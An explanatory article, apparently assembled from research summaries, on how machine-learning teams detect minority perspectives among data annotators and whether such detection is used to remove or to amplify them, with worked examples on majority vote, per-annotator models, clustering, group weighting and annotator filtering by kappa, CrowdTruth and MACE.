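# Finding minority perspectives in annotation data: removal to improve models and curation to amplify marginalised groups

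## What is a minority perspective in training data, and why is finding one called dual use?

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. For instance, a company that wants software to catch abusive comments might pay people, called annotators or raters, to mark a few thousand comments as toxic or not toxic, then train a model to reproduce their answers. Annotators often disagree. When a smaller group of them consistently disagrees with the rest in the same way, that group's shared pattern of judgement is a minority perspective.

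Several research groups have built methods that find minority perspectives in a dataset, and some have warned that these methods are dual use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A developer who knows which annotators see things differently can give their answers more weight, so that the model serves people whose views would otherwise be ignored. The developer can also delete those answers, so that the model scores better when tested against everyone else's.

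### From many answers to one label

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual steps in making a dataset. Its makers pick the texts, define what they want to detect, write guidelines, have several people label the texts, measure how well the labellers agree, and merge their labels. The merged label is called the gold label and is treated as the correct answer. Developers train a model on gold labels and usually test it against them too, so a view lost in the merging is missing from both training and testing.

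The most common way to merge annotators' labels is majority vote, where the gold label is whatever most annotators chose. Some teams require a supermajority or a unanimous vote. If there is no majority, they discard the item or ask one more person. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes majority vote as easy to implement and hard to beat with more complex methods, but also cites researcher Matthew Lease's 2011 warning that it might drown out valid minority voices. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that majority vote was still the standard way to resolve disagreement.

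These votes can involve very few people. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators gave 86,529 answers on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, or about three per post. When a post has three answers, two people can decide whether it is labelled hate speech.

### A worked example

Suppose ten annotators each label the same 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Three of the annotators belong to a group, G.

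| Comments | The three members of G | The other seven | Gold label by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 70 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 20 | toxic | not toxic | not toxic |

G finds 30 comments toxic, but the gold labels mark only 10 of them as toxic. A model that reproduces the gold labels perfectly scores 100% on its test and agrees with each of the seven on all 100 comments. It agrees with each member of G on only 80, and misses two thirds of the comments they consider toxic. Its average agreement across all ten people is still 94%, because the vote overrules only 60 of the 1,000 individual answers. This makes the loss easy to overlook in any summary figure.

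Real datasets are messier because few annotators read everything. If only three of the ten, picked at random, label each comment, roughly as in the Gab corpus, each of the 20 contested comments has an 18% chance of getting at least two annotators from G, which flips its gold label to toxic. It has a 29% chance of getting none from G, which makes the recorded labels unanimously "not toxic". On average, about four of the 20 comments end up toxic and 16 not toxic, and about six of those 16 have unanimous labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that training data can therefore contain two posts with the same offensive phrase but opposite gold labels, because different people happened to read them.

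### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into problems with the task or the work (vague guidelines, missing context, careless annotators), ambiguity in the text, and differences in the annotators' perspectives. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues drew up a similar taxonomy and applied it by hand to part of a Twitter dataset, since the cause of a disagreement is rarely obvious from the labels alone.

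Careless annotators make mistakes, and spammers answer without doing the task. But careful readers can also disagree when a text is ambiguous. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of someone who, asked whether everything is OK, replies that they are just mad at their agent, which could mean yes or no. Collecting more answers does not always resolve such disagreement. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another, however many more ratings were collected.

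Annotators also disagree because of stable differences in their views. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically labelled hate speech differently from crowd workers. They also cite a project on gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students.

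In the worked example, the pattern of dissent reveals its cause. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. If the dissenters on each comment were three random people who had made a mistake, the chance of the same three dissenting on all 20 comments would be below one in 10³⁹. But this pattern is visible only in annotator-level labels, which record each person's answers. A common measure of disagreement multiplies the number of "toxic" answers by the number of "not toxic" answers and divides by the square of the total. It gives 0.21 for every contested comment (the maximum is 0.25), whether or not the same three people dissent each time.

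Another clue is whether annotators give the same answer when they label the same item again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) proposes using this alongside agreement between annotators. If someone gives the same unusual answer twice, it is probably their actual view rather than a mistake.

Many teams do not look for minority perspectives. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) quotes a review by Kapania and colleagues, who found that machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. The paper traces part of the trouble to the word "bias". An annotator is biased in the statistical sense if their answers are far from the average, but in everyday speech "biased" means prejudiced. The three members of G are statistically biased by construction, which doesn't show that they are prejudiced. The average answer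 may itself reflect prejudice. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) cites evidence that annotators with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against that group as hateful.

### Few, marginalised, or written about

The word "minority" is similarly confusing, because researchers use it for annotators who are few in number, for groups with little social power, and loosely for the texts that such groups write or appear in.

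A perspective is a minority in a dataset when relatively few of the annotators hold it. *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) studied a dataset in which 784 people judged whether sentences from news articles were politically biased. About 44% of them leaned left and 27% leaned right, so right-leaning judgements count as a minority voice in that study. This does not imply that American conservatives are marginalised, and with different recruits the left could have been the minority.

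A marginalised group has little social power, whatever its share of the annotators. Such groups are often also a minority of annotators, since the usual recruiting platforms do not mirror the population. Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young. But if a team recruits all its annotators from a marginalised group, that group's view will win every vote. A group can also be too small to find. In a second dataset, on global warming, the survey form put everyone who was not a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent into an "other" category of 4%, and Vitsakis and colleagues could not separate those people from the rest.

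Members of a group may also disagree with one another. The worked example simplifies this by having all three members of G answer alike. Fleisig and colleagues report earlier work in which race helped to predict disagreement over hate speech, while gender and education did not.

Deleting an annotator's answers leaves every text in place, but filtering the texts themselves can remove a minority's writing. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite several studies in which toxicity models overestimated how toxic African American English is. A developer who discards whatever such a model flags will lose text by Black writers, even if no Black annotator worked on the dataset.

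Gupta and colleagues build the distinction into their model. Each training example records the text, the annotator's group, the group the text concerns, and the answer. They record both groups because a person's knowledge depends on the subject. Members of G are in-group annotators for comments about G and out-group annotators for comments about anyone else. If the 20 contested comments are insults aimed at G, there is a good argument that G's three answers should count for more than the other seven. If the comments are about football referees, G's answers are a minority opinion like any other.

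### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep this kind of disagreement because it is information. *What Majority Labels Hide* traces the idea to Aroyo and Welty, who argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items rather than annotators' mistakes. Plank later proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers cannot all be right.

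Perspectivists disagree about how much use to make of annotators' separate answers. Frenda and colleagues call perspectivism weak if it only collects and analyses those answers, and strong if it also uses them to train or test models. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines weak perspectivism as an approach that may weight annotators differently but still ends in a single label, and strong perspectivism as one that abandons the single label altogether. In the worked example, a model that learns all ten annotators' answers separately and then takes a vote among its ten predictions is strongly perspectivist by Frenda and colleagues' definition but weakly so by the 2026 one. The model still misses 20 of G's 30 toxic comments.

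None of this requires accepting every answer. Fleisig and colleagues say that an annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and they concede that perspectivist methods will see limited use until there are ways to remove spam without removing dissent. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several classes of perspectivist algorithm and found that they generally predict annotators who tend to agree with others better than they predict the dissenters they are meant to serve.

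Perspectivists also ask dataset makers to publish annotator-level labels, and according to *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) a small but growing number now do. Finding G requires these labels, whatever the purpose.

### The dual-use claim

Vitsakis and colleagues make the dual-use claim in the ethics section of their 2024 paper, which presents a method for clustering annotators by how they answer. They write that such methods can identify the perspectives of marginalised minorities in a dataset and so lead to "their removal in order to enhance a model's general performance". They contrast this with a proposal by Gaci and colleagues (2023) to use such methods to curate datasets that amplify specific marginalised groups. They cite earlier work for both uses and urge researchers to be open about how they intend to use the method.

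In the worked example, both uses start from the same three annotators. A developer can delete G's 300 answers. The remaining 700 agree perfectly, and the gold labels don't change because the vote had already overruled G, but nobody can later recover G's view from the dataset. Alternatively, the developer can let G's answers decide the labels, which raises the number of comments labelled toxic from 10 to 30.

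The claim is about "marginalised" minorities, while the minorities in the experiments are people such as right-leaning newsreaders. Clustering finds groups of people who answer alike but cannot show which groups lack power, so anyone who wants to amplify a marginalised group has to determine which groups are marginalised some other way.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues described the harmful use three years earlier, without the term "dual use". Their model has a shared core and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator, and the heads vote on the final answer. They worried that someone might weight the heads to predict the majority label better. Heads that often disagree with the majority would then be the obvious ones to drop, and minority views could end up worse off than under an ordinary vote. In the example, with ten voters, G needs three of the other seven to agree before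 a comment is labelled toxic. Once G's heads have no weight, it takes four of the seven. The researchers also suggest keeping only the "top-performing" heads when annotators have each labelled too little, which is very nearly the misuse they worried about if performance means agreement with the majority label.

Plank used the term "dual use" in 2022 for the opposite danger, that amplifying some people's voices might harm others. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) gives an example. Its method gives more influence to people who label only a few items. According to its ethics section, a coordinated, ill-meaning minority could exploit this, but the benefit of including everyone is far greater.

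Vitsakis and colleagues see amplification as the good use, while Plank sees it as the risky one. Both can be right, because whether amplification does good or harm depends on who is in the minority. The table of answers would be the same whether the three annotators in G were members of an ethnic minority who recognise coded insults that the other seven miss, or friends who had agreed beforehand to flag every comment praising a politician they dislike.

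## How do models find minority perspectives among annotators?

In the worked example, anyone can pick out G by looking at the answers, because all ten annotators labelled all 100 comments. Real tables of answers are mostly blank. The 18 annotators of the Gab corpus filled about 17% of theirs, and the 82 annotators of GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, filled about 4%. Two annotators with the same outlook may have labelled few of the same posts, which makes their similarity hard to notice.

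Researchers train models to predict how each annotator would answer, including on texts the annotator never read, and then look for patterns in the predictions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and describes a gradual move towards such models. Older models assume that every text has one hidden true label and attribute any departure from it to the annotator's unreliability, so they treat a minority perspective as an error. Newer models treat each person's answer as worth predicting. Some identify the annotator only by an arbitrary number, while others also use the annotator's demographic group.

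### One prediction head per annotator

The model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built uses the language model BERT as its shared core, or encoder, which turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. The model has a separate head for each annotator, which uses those numbers to predict that person's answer.

Suppose annotator 7 marks a post as hate speech, annotator 12 marks it as harmless, and the other 16 never see it. Training moves head 7 towards "hate" and head 12 towards "not hate", and doesn't change the other 16 heads. Both labels also adjust the shared encoder. Each head therefore learns only from its own annotator's labels, but uses a representation of language that everyone's labels helped shape.

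Once trained, every head can predict a label for every comment, which fills in the blank cells of the table. If only three of the ten annotators in the worked example label each comment, each person labels about 30 comments, of which about six are contested. G's three heads would have to learn what G objects to from those few cases, then predict "toxic" on the contested comments their annotators never saw. If they do, G's shared pattern of disagreement reappears in the predictions.

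The researchers tested the design on the Gab corpus by combining the 18 heads' predictions by vote and comparing the result with the majority label. Precision is the share of flagged posts whose majority label was hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 |
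| Separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder with one head per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Separate models for each annotator did badly, presumably because each was trained on only one person's labels. The shared encoder solved that problem with almost no extra computation. It outperformed the ordinary model because it raised fewer false alarms, though it missed more hateful posts. Everyone who labelled one post saying that it is OK to be a Nazi called it hate speech, but only 44% of the heads did, so the majority vote classified it as not hateful.

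A moderator could also use disagreement among the heads to decide which posts need a human reader. It tracked the real annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. On the earlier scale from 0 to 0.25, the heads' disagreement averaged 0.05 when their vote was right and 0.17 when it was wrong.

The table measures agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show that the heads capture minority perspectives. The researchers also compared the heads' predictions with individual answers and got an F1 of 63.2. But that figure pools all the answers, so good predictions for people who labelled a lot or who usually agree with others can hide poor predictions for everyone else.

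A model with a separate head for each annotator needs a lot of data from each person. On the full GoEmotions dataset, combining the heads' votes gave better results than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Six annotators had given fewer than 100 answers for training, and some heads had no positive example of an emotion to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 answers each, the heads did better on four of the six emotions, though the margins were small compared with the variation between runs. Some datasets have over 8,000 annotators, and training a separate head for each would take a lot of computation. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who agree with one another and training one head for each group.

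Another solution replaces the heads with an embedding for each annotator, a list of numbers that the model adds to those representing the text. All annotators then share a single final layer. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* compares the two designs on three datasets, using an F1 score that gives every annotator equal weight, however few labels they provided. On offensive tweets, which 819 people had labelled about 60 times each, embeddings scored 69.7 and heads 61.9. An ordinary model without annotator information scored 66.8. Heads also scored below the ordinary model on the other two datasets, so separate heads can reduce performance when there are few labels per annotator.

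Both designs helped dissenters relative to everyone else. On the same tweets, the ordinary model's accuracy was 0.14 lower for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority than for the rest. Heads and embeddings each reduced this gap to 0.07.

Lowmanstone and colleagues give the broadest estimate of what remains, having run 15 algorithms, including one with a head per annotator, on 46 datasets. They scored each annotator by how often others disagreed with them, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in that score raised the squared prediction error by about 2.5% of the maximum possible. If all the answers and predictions are yes or no, that means two or three more wrong predictions per hundred. Part of this modest increase probably comes from careless annotators, whose answers are hard to predict because they follow no pattern.

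They found no significant penalty for annotators who had labelled few items, which seems to conflict with the poor performance of heads when data is scarce. This may be because their analysis gave more influence to annotators with more answers in the test set, and because most of their algorithms were not head-based.

A developer can also plot the embeddings to find annotators who often disagree with the majority. To interpret the plot, the researchers behind the embedding method added 16 invented annotators to each dataset, eight who always gave the majority answer and eight who always gave a different one. After training, the two groups sat far apart, and the real annotators spread out according to how often they sided with the majority. But the invented dissenters held no view, because they contradicted the majority whatever it was. Distance from the majority is therefore a poor sign of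 a shared perspective, and the researchers say they did not solve the problem of separating noise from real disagreement.

### Clustering without demographic data

Vitsakis and colleagues wanted to find groups of answers that reflect similar views without deciding in advance which groups to look for. They object to sorting annotators by demographics because people who share a label often disagree. They also object to methods that record only how divided the annotators were on each text, since this merges different minorities into one. Their method has five steps.

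1. They train a model to predict each annotator's answer to each text. The model receives the text and an arbitrary number for the annotator, and nothing about the person's politics, age or education.
2. For each pairing of a text and an annotator, they take the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the model computes just before its prediction. Pairings that the model handles in a similar way should have similar hidden states.
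3. They compress each list to two numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
4. They sort the points into clusters with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until little changes.
5. Only then do they look up the annotators' demographics, to see whether some clusters contain an unusual share of one group.

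The experiments used the dataset of potentially biased news sentences described earlier, which covers 14 divisive topics, and a second dataset in which people said whether they agreed with statements about global warming. The best version of the method processes the text and the annotator numbers together, so that each can influence how the model represents the other. It predicted individual answers with an F1 of 0.72 on the news sentences and 0.63 on global warming.

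| | News sentences | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 784 | 398 |
| Clusters | 19 | 15 |
| Silhouette score | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Clusters that stood out politically | 7 (36.8%) | 6 (40%) |
| Clusters that stood out by education | 4 (21.1%) | 3 (20%) |

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A point that scores 0.53 is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. Vitsakis and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for moderately good clusters, and their clusters score just above it.

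That separation exists only after UMAP has compressed the data. In the original hidden states, the silhouette on the news sentences was 0.01, or almost no separation. UMAP can reveal structure that is hard to measure in many dimensions, but it can also exaggerate gaps. A high silhouette also does not mean that the clusters represent perspectives. When the researchers used PCA, a simpler compression method, the silhouette was slightly higher at 0.54, but only 15% of the clusters stood out politically. They inspected those clusters and found that most had formed around individual annotators' numbers or similar sentences.

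The number of clusters is uncertain too. The researchers tried values from 2 to 19 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score. For the news sentences, that was 19, the largest value they allowed, so a larger number might have scored better.

### How strong is the political result?

A cluster counted as standing out if its mix of political labels differed from that of the whole dataset by more than 10%. On the news sentences, 12 of the 19 clusters did not stand out. Vitsakis and colleagues also tried six model designs. With UMAP and K-means, the share of clusters that stood out ranged from 0% to 36.8% across these designs, and the headline result comes from the best one.

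The researchers do not say how many clusters would stand out by chance. This matters because, as they acknowledge, the model may have found annotator numbers easier to learn from than behaviour. In the worst case, it grouped answers only by who gave them, and each of the 19 clusters holds the answers of about 41 people. If those people were a random selection from the 784, the share on the left, centre or right would differ from the overall share by at least ten percentage points in roughly a third of the clusters, which is about what the researchers found. On global warming, with about 27 people per cluster, this would happen in about half of the clusters, more than the 40% they found. Chance explains much less if each person's answers are spread over many clusters, because each cluster then includes answers from more people.

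A few clusters are too lopsided to be due to chance, even in the worst case. Republicans were 21% of the global warming annotators but 66% of one cluster, more than five standard deviations above the share expected in a random group of 27. People with a higher degree were also over-represented in it. The cluster's answers fit that description, since its members agreed with technical statements about the climate on which others were mostly neutral. The model had no data on politics or education, yet it found what looks like the view of well-educated Republicans, a minority within a minority. On the news sentences, right-leaning annotators were 27% of the total but 51% of one cluster, which is also unlikely to be chance.

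Other clusters are less convincing. One that the researchers call a minority voice was 37% centre, 32% left and 31% right. It contained the same sentence about transgender athletes twice, once with the label "biased" and once without. It is hard to see what perspective that cluster represents.

The method can therefore find real minority perspectives, but 36.8% is weak evidence of how often it does. A convincing test would shuffle the political labels among annotators many times and count how many clusters stood out each time.

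The clusters also group answers rather than people, so one person can appear in several. This fits the idea that someone may side with the majority on taxes and with a minority on immigration. It also makes the output easy to misuse, because a developer can remove dissent just by deleting clusters whose answers often differ from the gold labels, without doing the fifth step. Amplifying a marginalised group still requires demographic data or a careful reading of the texts.

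### Models that know the annotator's group

Other researchers tell the model which groups the annotator belongs to. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, wanted to find texts that offend the people they are about, even when most annotators don't find them offensive. They used a dataset in which five people rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and each person rated about 20 comments.

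Their system has two parts. The first predicts how a person would rate a comment, using the comment and a short plain-English description of the person's age, race, gender, education, politics, religion, and answers to a survey about life online. The second identifies the groups that the comment might harm. The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to those groups.

| Information given to the model | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
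|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and an identifier for the annotator | 0.92 |
| Comment and race | 0.88 |
| Comment and all demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, all demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Race alone did not help. Race combined with two survey answers (whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem, and which social media they use) did as well as the full set of demographics. All the survey answers together were as useful as all the demographics, although the question about toxic posts alone reduced the error only to 0.87. Xu and Jurgens found that the value of demographics depends on the task. Demographics often help explain judgements of toxicity but not, for example, judgements of whether two words have similar meanings.

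When predicting the average rating given by the people a comment was about, the full system cut the error from 0.76 to 0.59. Its main weakness is identifying those people, because if it picks the wrong group, it predicts the wrong people's opinion. Fleisig and colleagues labelled 100 comments by hand and found that the system identified exactly the right groups in 58 and was at least partly right in 81.

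Gupta and colleagues published a model in November 2026 that builds the two groups into its structure. Let *x* be the text, *a* the annotator's group and *t* the group that the text is about. The model first computes

z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings eₐ and eₜ represent the two groups, and Wₐ and Wₜ convert them to the same length as h(x) so that the model can add everything together. Each group of annotators has its own head, gₐ, and so does each group that texts are about, gₜ. The model adds their outputs,

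score = gₐ(z) + gₜ(z)

and converts the result into a probability that annotators from group *a* would call the text toxic.

Adding a part for the annotator's group to a part for the target group solves a shortage of data. The researchers used four racial groups, which gives 16 combinations of annotator and target. White annotators made 76% of the judgements in their main dataset, while only 621 judgements (1.2%) were by Asian annotators on posts about Asian people. A separate head for that combination would have only those 621 examples to learn from. In the additive model, the head for Asian annotators learns from all 3,530 of their judgements, and the head for posts about Asian people learns from all 7,394 judgements of such posts. The model can still learn effects specific to the combination, because the annotators' head takes as input a representation already shifted by the target group.

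The model predicted the judgements of people from the group each post was about with an average F1 of 0.65. A model that follows Fleisig and colleagues in adding the annotator's group to the text reached 0.55, and one given only the post's target group reached 0.49. When software guessed the target group, the scores fell to 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45 respectively.

Recall also varied less between groups, with a gap of 0.17 between the highest and lowest, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the other two models. The model still missed many posts that annotators from the targeted group considered toxic. It caught 70% of the posts about Black people that Black annotators considered toxic, but only 53% of the equivalent posts for Asian people.

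### Where removal and amplification part

A model like this produces several predictions for each text, one for each group of annotators, but a moderation system usually needs one decision. Gupta and colleagues combine the predictions with a group weight, π(a, t), which sets how much group *a*'s predicted judgement counts when the text is about group *t*. The weights for any one target add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum:

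final score = Σₐ π(a, t) × P(toxic | x, a, t)

Suppose the model predicts a 0.9 probability that G would judge a comment toxic and a 0.2 probability that everyone else would. If G's weight is *w*, the final score is 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), or 0.2 + 0.7*w*. The system removes comments that score above 0.5.

| Weight for G | Final score | Decision | How someone might arrive at this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
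| 0 | 0.20 | Keep | Ignore G |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | Keep | Count every annotator equally (G is three of the ten) |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Remove | Count both groups equally |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | Remove | Favour G |
| 1 | 0.90 | Remove | Listen only to G, because the comment is about G |

The decision changes when G's weight passes three sevenths, or about 0.43. The model, the comment and the predictions are the same in every row. Requiring equal treatment doesn't determine the decision either, because the comment stays if each person counts equally but is removed if each group does.

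For this comment, ignoring G gives the same result as counting every annotator equally, because G loses either way. A weight of 0 does harm in closer cases. If the others' probability were 0.4 instead of 0.2, a weight of 0.3 for G would give a score of 0.55 and the system would remove the comment, while a weight of 0 would give 0.40 and the comment would stay. With G at 0.9, these two weights lead to different decisions whenever the others' probability is between about 0.33 and 0.5, so a weight of 0 removes G's influence when the other annotators are unsure.

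A developer can make the same choice with the other methods. Heads can have unequal votes, and jury learning, a related system, lets the developer choose which kinds of annotator vote. With clusters, the developer can delete a group's answers before training or add extra copies of them. Group weights are easier to change than training data because they don't require retraining. A weight of 0 excludes G's predictions, but G's answers have already helped to train the shared encoder, and the developer can restore the predictions' influence by changing one number. If the developer deletes G's answers before training, the model has no prediction for G to restore.

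Gupta and colleagues list several reasonable ways to set the weights, such as favouring the group that a text is about, treating all groups equally or following a platform's policy. They warn that someone could also set the weights to favour already privileged groups. They tested only a weight of 1 for the group the text is about and 0 for all others, so their experiments do not show how well any mixture of groups works.

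Amplification also depends on predicting G's judgements correctly, and dissenters are harder to predict. Suppose the model has learned too little from G and gives the comment a probability of 0.5 in G's judgement when the correct figure is 0.9. A weight of 0.7 then produces a final score of 0.41, the same as an accurate prediction with a weight of 0.3. The comment therefore stays up even though the developer has more than doubled G's weight.

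## How does quality control remove annotators who disagree?

Developers can remove a minority perspective by accident when they try to remove spammers. Many teams score each annotator's reliability and delete all the answers of the people who score lowest, which is called annotator filtering. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams still commonly base these scores on the answers alone, even though other evidence exists, such as time spent on the task. Most such scores count disagreement with other people as a sign of carelessness, so the three members of G, who disagree with everyone else on a fifth of the comments, can look much like spammers.

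### How the scores work

The simplest score is average agreement. For each pair of annotators, the team works out how often the two gave the same answer, then averages each person's figures over all their pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck, since two people who each answer "not toxic" nine times out of ten will usually match even if neither of them reads anything. If pₒ is the share of items on which a pair agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each label, then

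κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

CrowdTruth is a set of quality measures whose designers wanted to preserve ambiguity in the data. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, score each annotator, or worker, by multiplying two kinds of agreement:

worker quality = worker–worker agreement × worker–unit agreement

Worker–worker agreement is an annotator's average similarity to each of the other annotators. Worker–unit agreement is their average similarity to everyone else's pooled answers on each item, or "unit". Both averages give less weight to items that divide the annotators, so disagreeing on an ambiguous text lowers an annotator's scores less. Item and annotator scores depend on each other, so the software starts them all at 1 and recalculates until they stabilise. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that worker–worker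 agreement can also reveal "communities of thought", groups of people who consistently answer alike.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a statistical model of how answers come about. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that every item *i* has one hidden true label, Tᵢ. Each annotator *j* has a competence, θⱼ, which is the probability that they make an effort on any given item. They also have a spamming strategy, ξⱼ, which is the mix of labels they give when they make no effort. An annotator who makes an effort always gives the true label. The probability that annotator *j* gives item *i* the label *a* is therefore

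P(a) = θⱼ + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a) if *a* is the true label, and

P(a) = (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a) if it is not.

The software has to estimate both the true labels and the annotators' competences. It starts from random guesses, works out the most likely labels given the competences, re-estimates the competences given those labels, and repeats.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets with answer keys from experts. The annotators had chosen the sense of a word, judged whether one sentence follows from another, or put events in order. The competence score from the best version of MACE correlated at 0.90 or higher with how often each annotator was right, while average kappa correlated at 0.13 to 0.80. MACE is good at finding careless annotators when a task has right answers.

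Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to keep every answer and give competent annotators more influence over the final label. They warned that deleting the annotators who agree least always improves the agreement figures, however good their work is, and that there is "no natural stopping point" until one annotator remains. But ranking annotators by MACE's competence score makes it easy to pick a cut-off, and researchers have since used the score to exclude annotators.

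### An eleventh annotator

Suppose a spammer joins the ten annotators in the worked example and answers "not toxic" to all 100 comments. The methods score the eleven people as follows.

| Score | The spammer | Each member of G | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Average Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| CrowdTruth worker quality, first round | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
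| MACE competence, if the majority's labels are true | 0 | 0.78 | 1 |

The spammer looks more reliable than the members of G when reliability is measured by raw agreement. The spammer matches each of the seven on 90 comments and each member of G on 70, for an average of 84. A member of G matches the other two members on all 100 comments, each of the seven on 80, and the spammer on 70, for an average of 83. A team that deletes the three lowest scorers therefore loses all of G and keeps the spammer. The gap widens if the team deletes one person at a time and recalculates, because after the first member of G is removed, the other two drop to an average of 81 and the spammer rises to 86.

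The spammer has the lowest kappa. Someone who always gives the same answer agrees with other people exactly as often as chance predicts, so their kappa is 0 with everyone. The members of G have the next lowest kappa, 0.49. Removing only the lowest-scoring annotator would be correct, but in practice teams don't know how many spammers they have, and removing the lowest four would also remove all of G.

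CrowdTruth ranks the spammer above G in its first round. Later rounds give the 20 contested comments less weight, which helps G, and the final scores of the two are within about 0.01 of each other.

In MACE, the result depends on which labels the software infers to be true. If it infers the majority's labels, the spammer gets a competence of 0. The members of G answered "toxic" on 20 of the 90 comments that are not toxic by those labels. The model fits this best by treating them as spamming two ninths of the time and always answering "toxic" when they spam, which gives them a competence of seven ninths, or 0.78.

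MACE can also favour G over the larger group. It fits the same answers slightly better if G is right about all 30 comments and the other seven annotators spam two thirds of the time, always answering "not toxic" when they do. MACE favours the majority under the starting assumptions that Hovy and colleagues recommend, which make such one-answer strategies less likely. In either case, the model allows only one true label per comment, so it treats one group's honest view as spam.

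### Tests on known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues measured how often this happens in real data, using two datasets in which someone had already identified the spammers by other means. The first, DICES-350, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, along with safety ratings from a diverse group of Americans (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The second is a survey of Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers about pay, privacy and how requesters treat them (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*).

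| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Items that everyone answered | 350 conversations | 16 questions |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Main signs of spam | Very fast work, or the same label for every conversation | Answers to free-text questions, which the researchers read by hand |

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE competence, CrowdTruth worker quality and average kappa, and removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. They also removed annotators at random for comparison. For each cut-off, they calculated accuracy, the share of annotators the method correctly classified as spammers or honest.

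Removing nobody gives an accuracy of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey, because most annotators are honest. Accuracy rises above that baseline only if more than half of the people removed are spammers. On the survey, no method beat the baseline at any cut-off, so at least half of the people each one removed were honest. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators and were most accurate at 2–4%, which is three to five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below it. An earlier study reported an accuracy of 88% for removing spammers with CrowdTruth's measures, which would be only slightly better than removing nobody on DICES-350.

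Fleisig and colleagues conclude that teams should remove fewer than 5% of annotators based on their answers. That means removing at most six people from DICES-350, which leaves at least 13 of its 19 spammers, and at most ten from the survey, which leaves at least 30 of its 40. These methods can't remove most of the spammers without also removing many honest annotators.

### What the filters take out

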